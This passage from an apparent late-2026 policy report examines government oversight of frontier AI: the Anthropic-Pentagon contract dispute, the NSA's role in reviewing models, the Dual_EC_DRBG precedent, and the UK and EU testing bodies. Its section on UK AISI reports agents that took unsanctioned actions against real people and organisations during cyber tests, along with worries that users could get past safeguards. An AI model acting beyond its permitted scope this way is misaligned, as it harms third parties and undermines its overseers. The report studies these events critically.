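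On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" and that no other appeals court could correct it because the D.C. Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The Supreme Court could still review the ruling.

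Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought one likely because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The request for a rehearing was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

The government could also appeal Lin's ruling, and *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported in August that observers expected it to. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude again. By September it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

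### Should the government or the developer set the limits?

The Pentagon's position rests on a serious democratic principle. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a military programme, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own rules of war, a commander would have to check several contracts before acting, and the company with the best model could in effect set the country's military policy. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

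A company's right to refuse doesn't conflict with this principle if the government can buy elsewhere, but the conflict grows when only one or two companies can supply what the military needs. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had a veto. Anthropic's limits also weren't a strong safeguard, because the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

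The main objection to any-lawful-use clauses is that "lawful" may not rule out much. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance. *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) identifies two of the gaps. Agencies can buy bulk data about Americans from data brokers, including data they couldn't otherwise obtain. And Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including messages to and from Americans.

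These gaps existed before language models, but the work of reading the data limited how much agencies could do with them. An analyst can closely study the movements and messages of a few people, but a model could do this for millions, even if agencies obtained every record lawfully.

The government also influences what counts as lawful. Its lawyers are usually the first to interpret the rules for intelligence work, and their interpretation is sometimes secret. From 2006, a secret court accepted the government's argument that the NSA could collect Americans' phone records in bulk because they were all "relevant" to terrorism investigations. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. A phone company that had agreed to "any lawful use" in 2006 would have had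 little basis for refusing to hand over its records.

Many of the specific American limits on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's own directive, which it can revise. International law still requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it doesn't clearly require a human to approve each attack. A contract that allows any lawful use would therefore let the Pentagon relax some of the limits on a supplier's product without renegotiating.

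Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks Congress should settle these questions. She wants it to close the data broker gap, reform Section 702 and write focused rules on AI in decisions to use lethal force. These laws would answer the democratic objection to corporate limits and make "lawful" a stronger standard. But Congress may take years to act, and until then contracts will set some of the limits by default.

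### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, while saying it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons. But the contract wording it published barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this limit would relax too.

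OpenAI also planned to keep its own technical safeguards, and after criticism it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI had just won business that his company had lost, so his judgment needs independent support. Unlike Anthropic's contractual limits, though, technical safeguards can directly prevent a prohibited use if the developer is able to detect and block it.

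Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted an all-lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before the February deadline. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. These agreements gave the Pentagon alternatives and made it harder for any one developer to refuse. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk a designation too.

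### How buying power becomes regulation

The government can use the same pressure to make developers take part in safety testing. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government review of models with advanced hacking skills. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026), who studies government contracts, argues that federal agencies could still make participation a practical necessity, because the government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may compete. She describes three ways agencies could do this.

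The most visible way to set conditions on government purchasing is by statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The law doesn't regulate what companies sell to private customers, but many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions, and other large buyers began asking for the same accessibility documentation. Congress could similarly require agencies to buy AI only from developers that submit their models for testing.

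The president can also act without Congress. After an executive order, OMB issues guidance, which agencies turn into contract terms, as has already happened with the administration's "unbiased AI principles". The Energy Department made compliance with them "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and its clause binds subcontractors at every level. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance could face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, so it has a strong reason to demand the same promises from its AI supplier.

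The third route needs no general rule. An agency can require bidders to participate in testing, or it can give participants higher scores. Suppose a software company wants to sell a records system to veterans' hospitals, and the agency prefers bidders whose AI model has been through government review. The company may then ask its model supplier to join the review, even if that supplier has never signed a federal contract. Outsiders would struggle to notice this kind of regulation because it would be scattered across thousands of bids and contracts.

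Tillipman's best evidence is the history of earlier programmes. FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services, began as OMB guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies before Congress wrote it into law. A cybersecurity programme for defense contractors similarly went from policy to enforceable contract terms. Her account of the AI order is still a prediction, and she acknowledges that suppliers can resist. Contractors narrowed and delayed the cybersecurity programme for years. Before Trump signed the AI order, the administration also cut the proposed period for government access to a model from 90 days to 30.

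Regulation by contract can serve the public. A buyer that insists on security testing may improve products for everyone, and it can act faster than a legislature. But the same method works just as well for removing safeguards. An agency could require a developer to test its model for dangerous hacking skills and, in the same contract, to give up its limits on using the model for surveillance.

### The clauses on supplier control

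NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI, contains both kinds of pressure. Constantin reports that it requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This rule addresses the fear in Michael's memorandum and is reasonable for a system that soldiers rely on in combat. But a developer sometimes has a safety reason to change a model quickly, for example after discovering that an attacker can make it leak secrets. The developer would have to wait for approval from the government, which, as the customer, might prefer to keep a flawed system running during an operation.

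The memorandum also tells defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Tillipman notes that this includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A "pattern of conduct" could mean repeated security failures, which would be a good reason to drop a supplier, or repeated refusals to accept the government's terms. The requirement that termination be lawful gives companies some protection, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens that protection while the ruling stands.

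The General Services Administration's draft AI terms would have spread the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. In March 2026, days after the Anthropic designation, the agency proposed that suppliers license their AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and that AI systems be barred from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. A civilian agency has a fair complaint when a model refuses legitimate work. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to fix the problem, without giving up its power to set limits. The draft terms would have settled such disagreements in the user's favour in advance.

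## Can an intelligence agency judge the models it wants to use?

The NSA probably knows more than any other US agency about measuring an AI model's hacking skills. It also has more to gain than most from getting such models early. Because the tests, their results and the rules for early access are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agency is acting as a tester or as a customer. No public evidence shows that it has abused its position as a tester, which it has held only since June 2026.

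### How the order works

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which have advanced hacking capabilities. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop a classified set of tests and the threshold for coverage. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

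Developers can refuse to give the government early access, and the order rules out using the review as a licensing scheme. But the NSA can label a model without the developer's consent, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, warned in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In practice, the NSA would need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, though it could test one already on sale. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the threshold.

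The order attaches no penalty to the label, but it directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get covered frontier models for cyber defence, where appropriate.

The civilian testers have a smaller role. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's director helps design the benchmark, a role that the first draft of the order didn't mention, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But NIST isn't among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about whether a model qualifies.

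### CAISI's work before June

CAISI had been testing frontier models since the Biden administration, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it their major new models before and after public release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results and left out some frontier developers. Microsoft later signed up too, announcing it in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

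The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says CAISI has completed more than forty evaluations and calls them a public track record. The number may be right, but CAISI appears to have published far fewer reports, so probably only the government and the developers have seen most of the results.

The NSA was already involved in model testing before the June order. It belonged to a taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI led, alongside the defense, energy and homeland security departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The order moved the final decision from CAISI, a civilian office, to the NSA, with civilians now in a consulting role.

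### Has CAISI resumed publishing?

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details, which came from unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI was to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

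There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Officials worried that people could use the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might show attackers where to start.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

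CAISI has since resumed publishing, at least in part. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) at its release. Its hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In November, CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much more people can do with a model than without one.

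CAISI seems to have published no report devoted to a new American frontier model between the June instruction and early December. This isn't good evidence about whether the White House still applies the pause to American models, because CAISI's best-known reports before June were also about Chinese models, and CAISI can test a downloadable model without promising its developer confidentiality. As a result, the public has more government information about DeepSeek and Z.ai than about the American models that US agencies are rushing to adopt.

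The "SI" in the draft's title stands for "super intelligence". In September, Trump ordered agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISSI also has conflicting duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it tests American models for national security risks and protects American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If CAISSI reported that an American model was dangerous, it would help the foreign regulators it is supposed to oppose.

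### The June export controls

On June 12, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that officials were worried users could word their requests to get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons.

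The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone's access. The shutdown lasted 19 days.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its products will find it hard to refuse a request. The left-leaning think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

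"De facto licensing" is a fair description of those few weeks. The order's disclaimer limits only its own section on frontier models and leaves export control law untouched, so it doesn't contradict that description. Two episodes are too few to show how officials will treat later releases. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, attributed the confusion to poor preparation. According to PYMNTS, he said the government hadn't hired the experts it needed and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

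The episode also suggests that the government doesn't always protect its own access. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute. If the NSA objected, its objection didn't prevent the controls. Public accounts don't establish whether it objected or whether it had asked for the controls.

### The unpublished framework

Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework for developers in early August. The White House doesn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). One open question is whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain's AISI because it tests American models too.

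The framework's scope is only partly known. Nothing in it restricts open models after their release, and the White House told major developers in August that the testing programme wouldn't include open-weight models. Excluding them is practical because a 30-day head start is of little use once anyone can download a model, and Chinese developers have no reason to submit theirs. As a result, the programme covers the models that the NSA can get only by asking their developers.

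De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking skills and keep some technical details secret. But she objects that officials are keeping much more than those details secret. For decades, the US government has published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, so companies could work out their obligations while its methods of assessment stayed classified. She thinks officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, the time limit for reviews, and yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and what they decided.

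De Mooy asks for categories of ability, which would reveal much less than the test questions, even though a government tester could argue that a published threshold would help developers train a model to score just below it. The secrecy also covers matters that have little to do with testing. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

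In October the White House gave a second intelligence official a role in overseeing frontier AI. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads a new Super Intelligence Force and may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Clayton also coordinates the intelligence agencies that the president told in June to give their staff the best models without delay.

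### What the NSA gains from early access

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He didn't specify which ones it already used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean using a model through the developer's service, running a copy on the government's own computers, or testing it before release. The order's review includes only testing before release.

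The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and checking how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Kosiba did not confirm this. If the report is right, the NSA was already exploring defensive and offensive uses of the kind of model that its director is to judge under the order.

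The NSA's cybersecurity staff help fix flaws in software that Americans rely on, while its intelligence staff use such flaws to break into foreign networks. Suppose a developer hands over a model for review, and the NSA's testers find that the model can break into a popular email server by exploiting a flaw. Reporting the flaw to the server's maker would protect American hospitals, but also a foreign ministry whose messages the NSA wants to read.

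Under the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. The published policy favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA runs the secretariat and most decisions are secret. The process also dates from a time when skilled people needed weeks or months to find a serious flaw, whereas a model like Mythos can find thousands.

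Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until someone stole the tool it had built to do so. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Many organisations still hadn't installed it that May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool and disrupted hospitals across England. The Congressional Research Service warns of a similar danger in the new review, because federal systems that hold sensitive details about many frontier models would be an attractive target for thieves.

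The order subjects government access to "use" requirements, along with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, so the framework could forbid the NSA from using a model for spying during the 30 days. Whether it does is secret. The order doesn't require the government to give up its access afterwards. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* raises the possibility that a developer and the government will keep a model to themselves and their chosen partners indefinitely.

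In most of the cases of governments regulating themselves, the danger was that officials would be too lenient towards a programme they wanted. The NSA could have reasons to be too strict as well as too lenient. It might set a low threshold to see more models, or favour a slow public release so that foreign rivals go without a tool it already has. It might also be lenient with a developer whose cooperation it needs. A record of strict decisions therefore wouldn't prove that the agency had put safety first.

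### The Dual_EC_DRBG precedent

The best-known case of the NSA's two missions conflicting concerns a random number generator. Encryption is only secure if nobody can guess the keys, so computers need unpredictable numbers to make the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate such numbers. The NSA backed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. Each round has two calculations:

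- The output is most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ*.
- The next secret number is the *x*-coordinate of *sP*.

Someone who sees only the output normally can't work out the next secret number. But whoever picked the two points could have started with a number *d* and chosen them so that *P* = *dQ*. That person could take an output, reconstruct the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

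This gives the next secret number, which determines every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. The standard didn't explain where its *P* and *Q* came from.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in the standard. In 2013 The New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has never publicly admitted that it knew *d*. In 2015 its director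 of research, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 warning "regrettable".

In 2012, intruders also took advantage of the weakness. The network equipment maker Juniper used the generator with its own value of *Q*, and the intruders secretly replaced that value in Juniper's code. Whoever knew the matching *d* could then read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not discover the change until 2015.

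The NSA had no formal power over NIST's standard but influenced it because NIST trusted its expertise. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director makes the decision. The two Microsoft researchers could find the problem because the standard was public, but nobody outside the government can examine the classified benchmark in the same way.

The comparison has a limit, though. Companies built Dual_EC_DRBG into their products, so a hidden flaw put their customers at risk directly. A skewed benchmark would do harm only through the decisions that officials based on it.

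### The request to pause cryptography research

A more recent dispute also concerns encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

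The NSA could have had a purely defensive reason for such a request. Replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years, and criminals could exploit a weakness that became public before then. But the agency also intercepts encrypted messages, so it could benefit from a weakness that only a few people know about. The request would look the same to an outsider in either case. What happens next would be better evidence of the agency's motive, especially whether it helps the companies warn the people who maintain the affected encryption.

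The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her argument weakens intelligence agencies' case for secrecy, because keeping a weakness secret also leaves Americans exposed to it if China's researchers can find it.

### The case for the NSA

The strongest reason to give the NSA this job is its experience with hacking. A tester has to judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network or only pass a textbook exercise, and few people outside intelligence agencies have the experience to do that. The agency also knows from classified sources which methods foreign hackers use and which networks they are targeting. A civilian office would need years to build similar expertise, and Khan's criticism suggests that the government hadn't started early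 enough.

A classified test also has a technical advantage. Developers can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and its score then no longer reflects its real ability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a firmer basis for review than Biden's 2023 order.

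The NSA also has staff whose main job is defence. It set up a cybersecurity directorate in 2019 and later a centre for AI security, which brought together its work on threats to AI, according to Defense Daily. In 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, although NSA hackers could have used it.

The NSA's influence on encryption standards has sometimes helped the public. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, and many cryptographers suspected it of planting a hidden weakness. More than a decade later, academics discovered a powerful new method of attack and found that the standard's design resisted it. However, the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the encryption easier to break by trying every possible key.

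The reassurance the defensive staff provide depends on who settles their disagreements with the intelligence staff. Both directorates answer to the NSA's director, who has long also led US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The separation isn't permanent either. The agency merged its earlier defensive arm with its spying operations in 2016 and created the present cybersecurity directorate three years later.

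The expertise argument supports giving the NSA a large role in testing. It doesn't show that the agency's director should also decide which models qualify, since the NSA contributed its knowledge to CAISI's taskforce without making the final decision.

### What a hacking benchmark leaves out

The order calls for a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and mentions no other danger. The secret version might test for others, but the threshold applies to hacking.

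| Risk | Part of the benchmark in the order? | Part of CAISSI's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at hacking | yes | yes |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | no | yes |
| Safeguards that users can get around | no | yes, for example in its report on GLM-5.2 |
| A model acting against its users' wishes | no | not named in its list of duties |
| Harm from widespread use, such as mass job losses | no | no |

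The officials who acted against Fable 5 in June were reportedly worried about its safeguards, including those against bioweapons. A test of hacking ability wouldn't have settled those concerns, because two models with the same score could pose very different risks if only one reliably refused dangerous requests.

A hacking test shows what a model can do when someone asks, but not what it might do on its own. During a routine cyber test in 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, which a capability score wouldn't have predicted.

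The biggest gap may be biology. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold, so it would not be a covered model for its developer to submit. CAISSI could still examine it, but only if the developer agreed or had already released it. CAISSI's evaluations are also unclassified, so they might have to leave out the most sensitive questions about how to build a weapon.

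## How do Britain and the EU combine promoting, buying and overseeing frontier AI?

Britain and the EU both put their testers of frontier models inside bodies that also promote AI. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical experts but can't make a developer do anything. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to a model and order it off the European market. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before those powers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

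The conflicts of interest at AISI and the AI Office come mainly from governments' hopes for economic growth and better public services. Neither body runs spying or military operations, so neither has the NSA's reasons for wanting the models it tests.

### AISI's place in government

In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology department, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for AI strategy and for spreading AI across the civil service, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The science department had already combined testing and promotion, so the move transferred an existing conflict of interest to a department closer to the prime minister.

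Some of the same people have worked on both promoting and overseeing AI. Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, now leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce's job is to set AI strategy and use AI for growth and public services. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. She left the two full-time posts in September but still advises the taskforce. Narayan works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

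There is no public evidence that these overlaps changed a test result, and they have a practical benefit. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November 2026 about the risk of losing control of AI, and on November 30 he quoted their letter when speaking to a parliamentary committee. A body more distant from government might have waited weeks for his attention.

AISI also has close links to the intelligence services. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. His official biography, *Interim Director*, says he worked on understanding AI threats and speeding up "responsible AI adoption" in the intelligence community. AISI's advertisement for a permanent director included leading its work with national security bodies among the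 duties.

Those bodies can give AISI classified information about how attackers work, as the NSA can for American testers. But in spring 2026 British intelligence services reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through AISI. This was part of AISI's job if the services only helped with testing, but if they used the model for their own operations, AISI was also their supplier, which would bring it closer to the NSA's position.

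### The agreements with developers

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2025 the government signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding with each company. The memoranda combine safety research with the government's plans to use AI and attract investment.

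| Company | Signed | Use and promotion | Work with AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | using Claude in public services | research on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | investment in data centres, and AI in areas such as justice, defence and education | more sharing of technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | an automated research laboratory and AI tools for scientists | joint research, including on monitoring how models reason |

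The first memorandum led to government work for Anthropic. In January 2026 the company announced that the science department had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government's website that would first serve job seekers. The department still housed AISI, so a damaging test result for an Anthropic model could have embarrassed both the company and the department, which was now a customer.

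The government can reasonably answer that a country with few frontier developers of its own has to offer foreign ones something. A company that wants public contracts has a reason to cooperate with the testers. But the same bargain could make testers cautious, because a company that dislikes their findings can stop sharing its models.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. It also created a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

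AISI's focus changed less than its new name suggests. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI has continued to study whether humans could lose control of AI.

But the risks the government left out include some of the most likely harms from its own use of AI. For example, other regulators would have to deal with a biased model that helps officials choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud. Those regulators may understand benefits and discrimination law better than AISI, but they have fewer experts on frontier models.

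### What happens if a developer says no?

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Later that month Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted American officials to check new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did. That may explain Anthropic's decision.

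On October 12 Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access, after British ministers had worked with Washington to restore it. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode showed that a foreign government can interrupt AISI's work even when the developers have agreed to cooperate.

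AISI also has no power to delay the release of a model it finds dangerous. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, incident reports, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists the lack of powers to demand access and to halt deployment among ten gaps in British law.

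Before renaming the institute, the UK government promised to put it on a statutory footing and impose binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But in July 2025, asked about statutory powers for AISI, a minister said that most AI should be regulated where people use it (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

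In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI compares poorly with those first inspectors, who numbered only four but could enter a mill without the owner's permission.

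One argument for a tester without powers is that companies may be more open with scientists who can't fine them. Such a tester also has less reason to distort its results, because it doesn't decide whether a model goes on sale. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. AISI could then remain a tester while ministers or a regulator acted on its findings, but nobody in Britain has the power to do that yet.

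### Does AISI publish unwelcome findings?

In August 2026 AISI published its report on the cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The report embarrassed AISI and two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and agents running on the two companies' models took unsanctioned actions in a small number of runs (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The report listed 19 such actions (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The test rules were permissive, so the number is weak evidence of how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

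The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped with the changes. AISI resumed most testing around October 1.

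The AI Security Institute also found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With a shorter gap, early access to American models may give governments less time to prepare.

The November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was also blunt. AISI's two directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (as reported in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). However, the letter is weaker evidence of independence than the August report, because Burnham wanted an international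 agreement on AI and the warning helped him argue for one.

A harder test would come if AISI found that a model the British government had just bought was unsafe for the use the government had planned. AISI doesn't seem to have published such a finding. No law requires it to publish its results, so outsiders can't tell whether it has never made one or has kept one private.

Parliament has also had trouble questioning AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of September 7, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. AISI was dealing with the testing incident at the time, which may explain the delay.

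### The AI Office inside the Commission

The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 within its digital policy department, DG CONNECT. The office has separate units for AI safety and for enforcing the rules, but they answer to the same director as the units that promote research, robotics and the use of AI. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen is responsible both for European "tech sovereignty", which includes reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, and for enforcing the AI Act.

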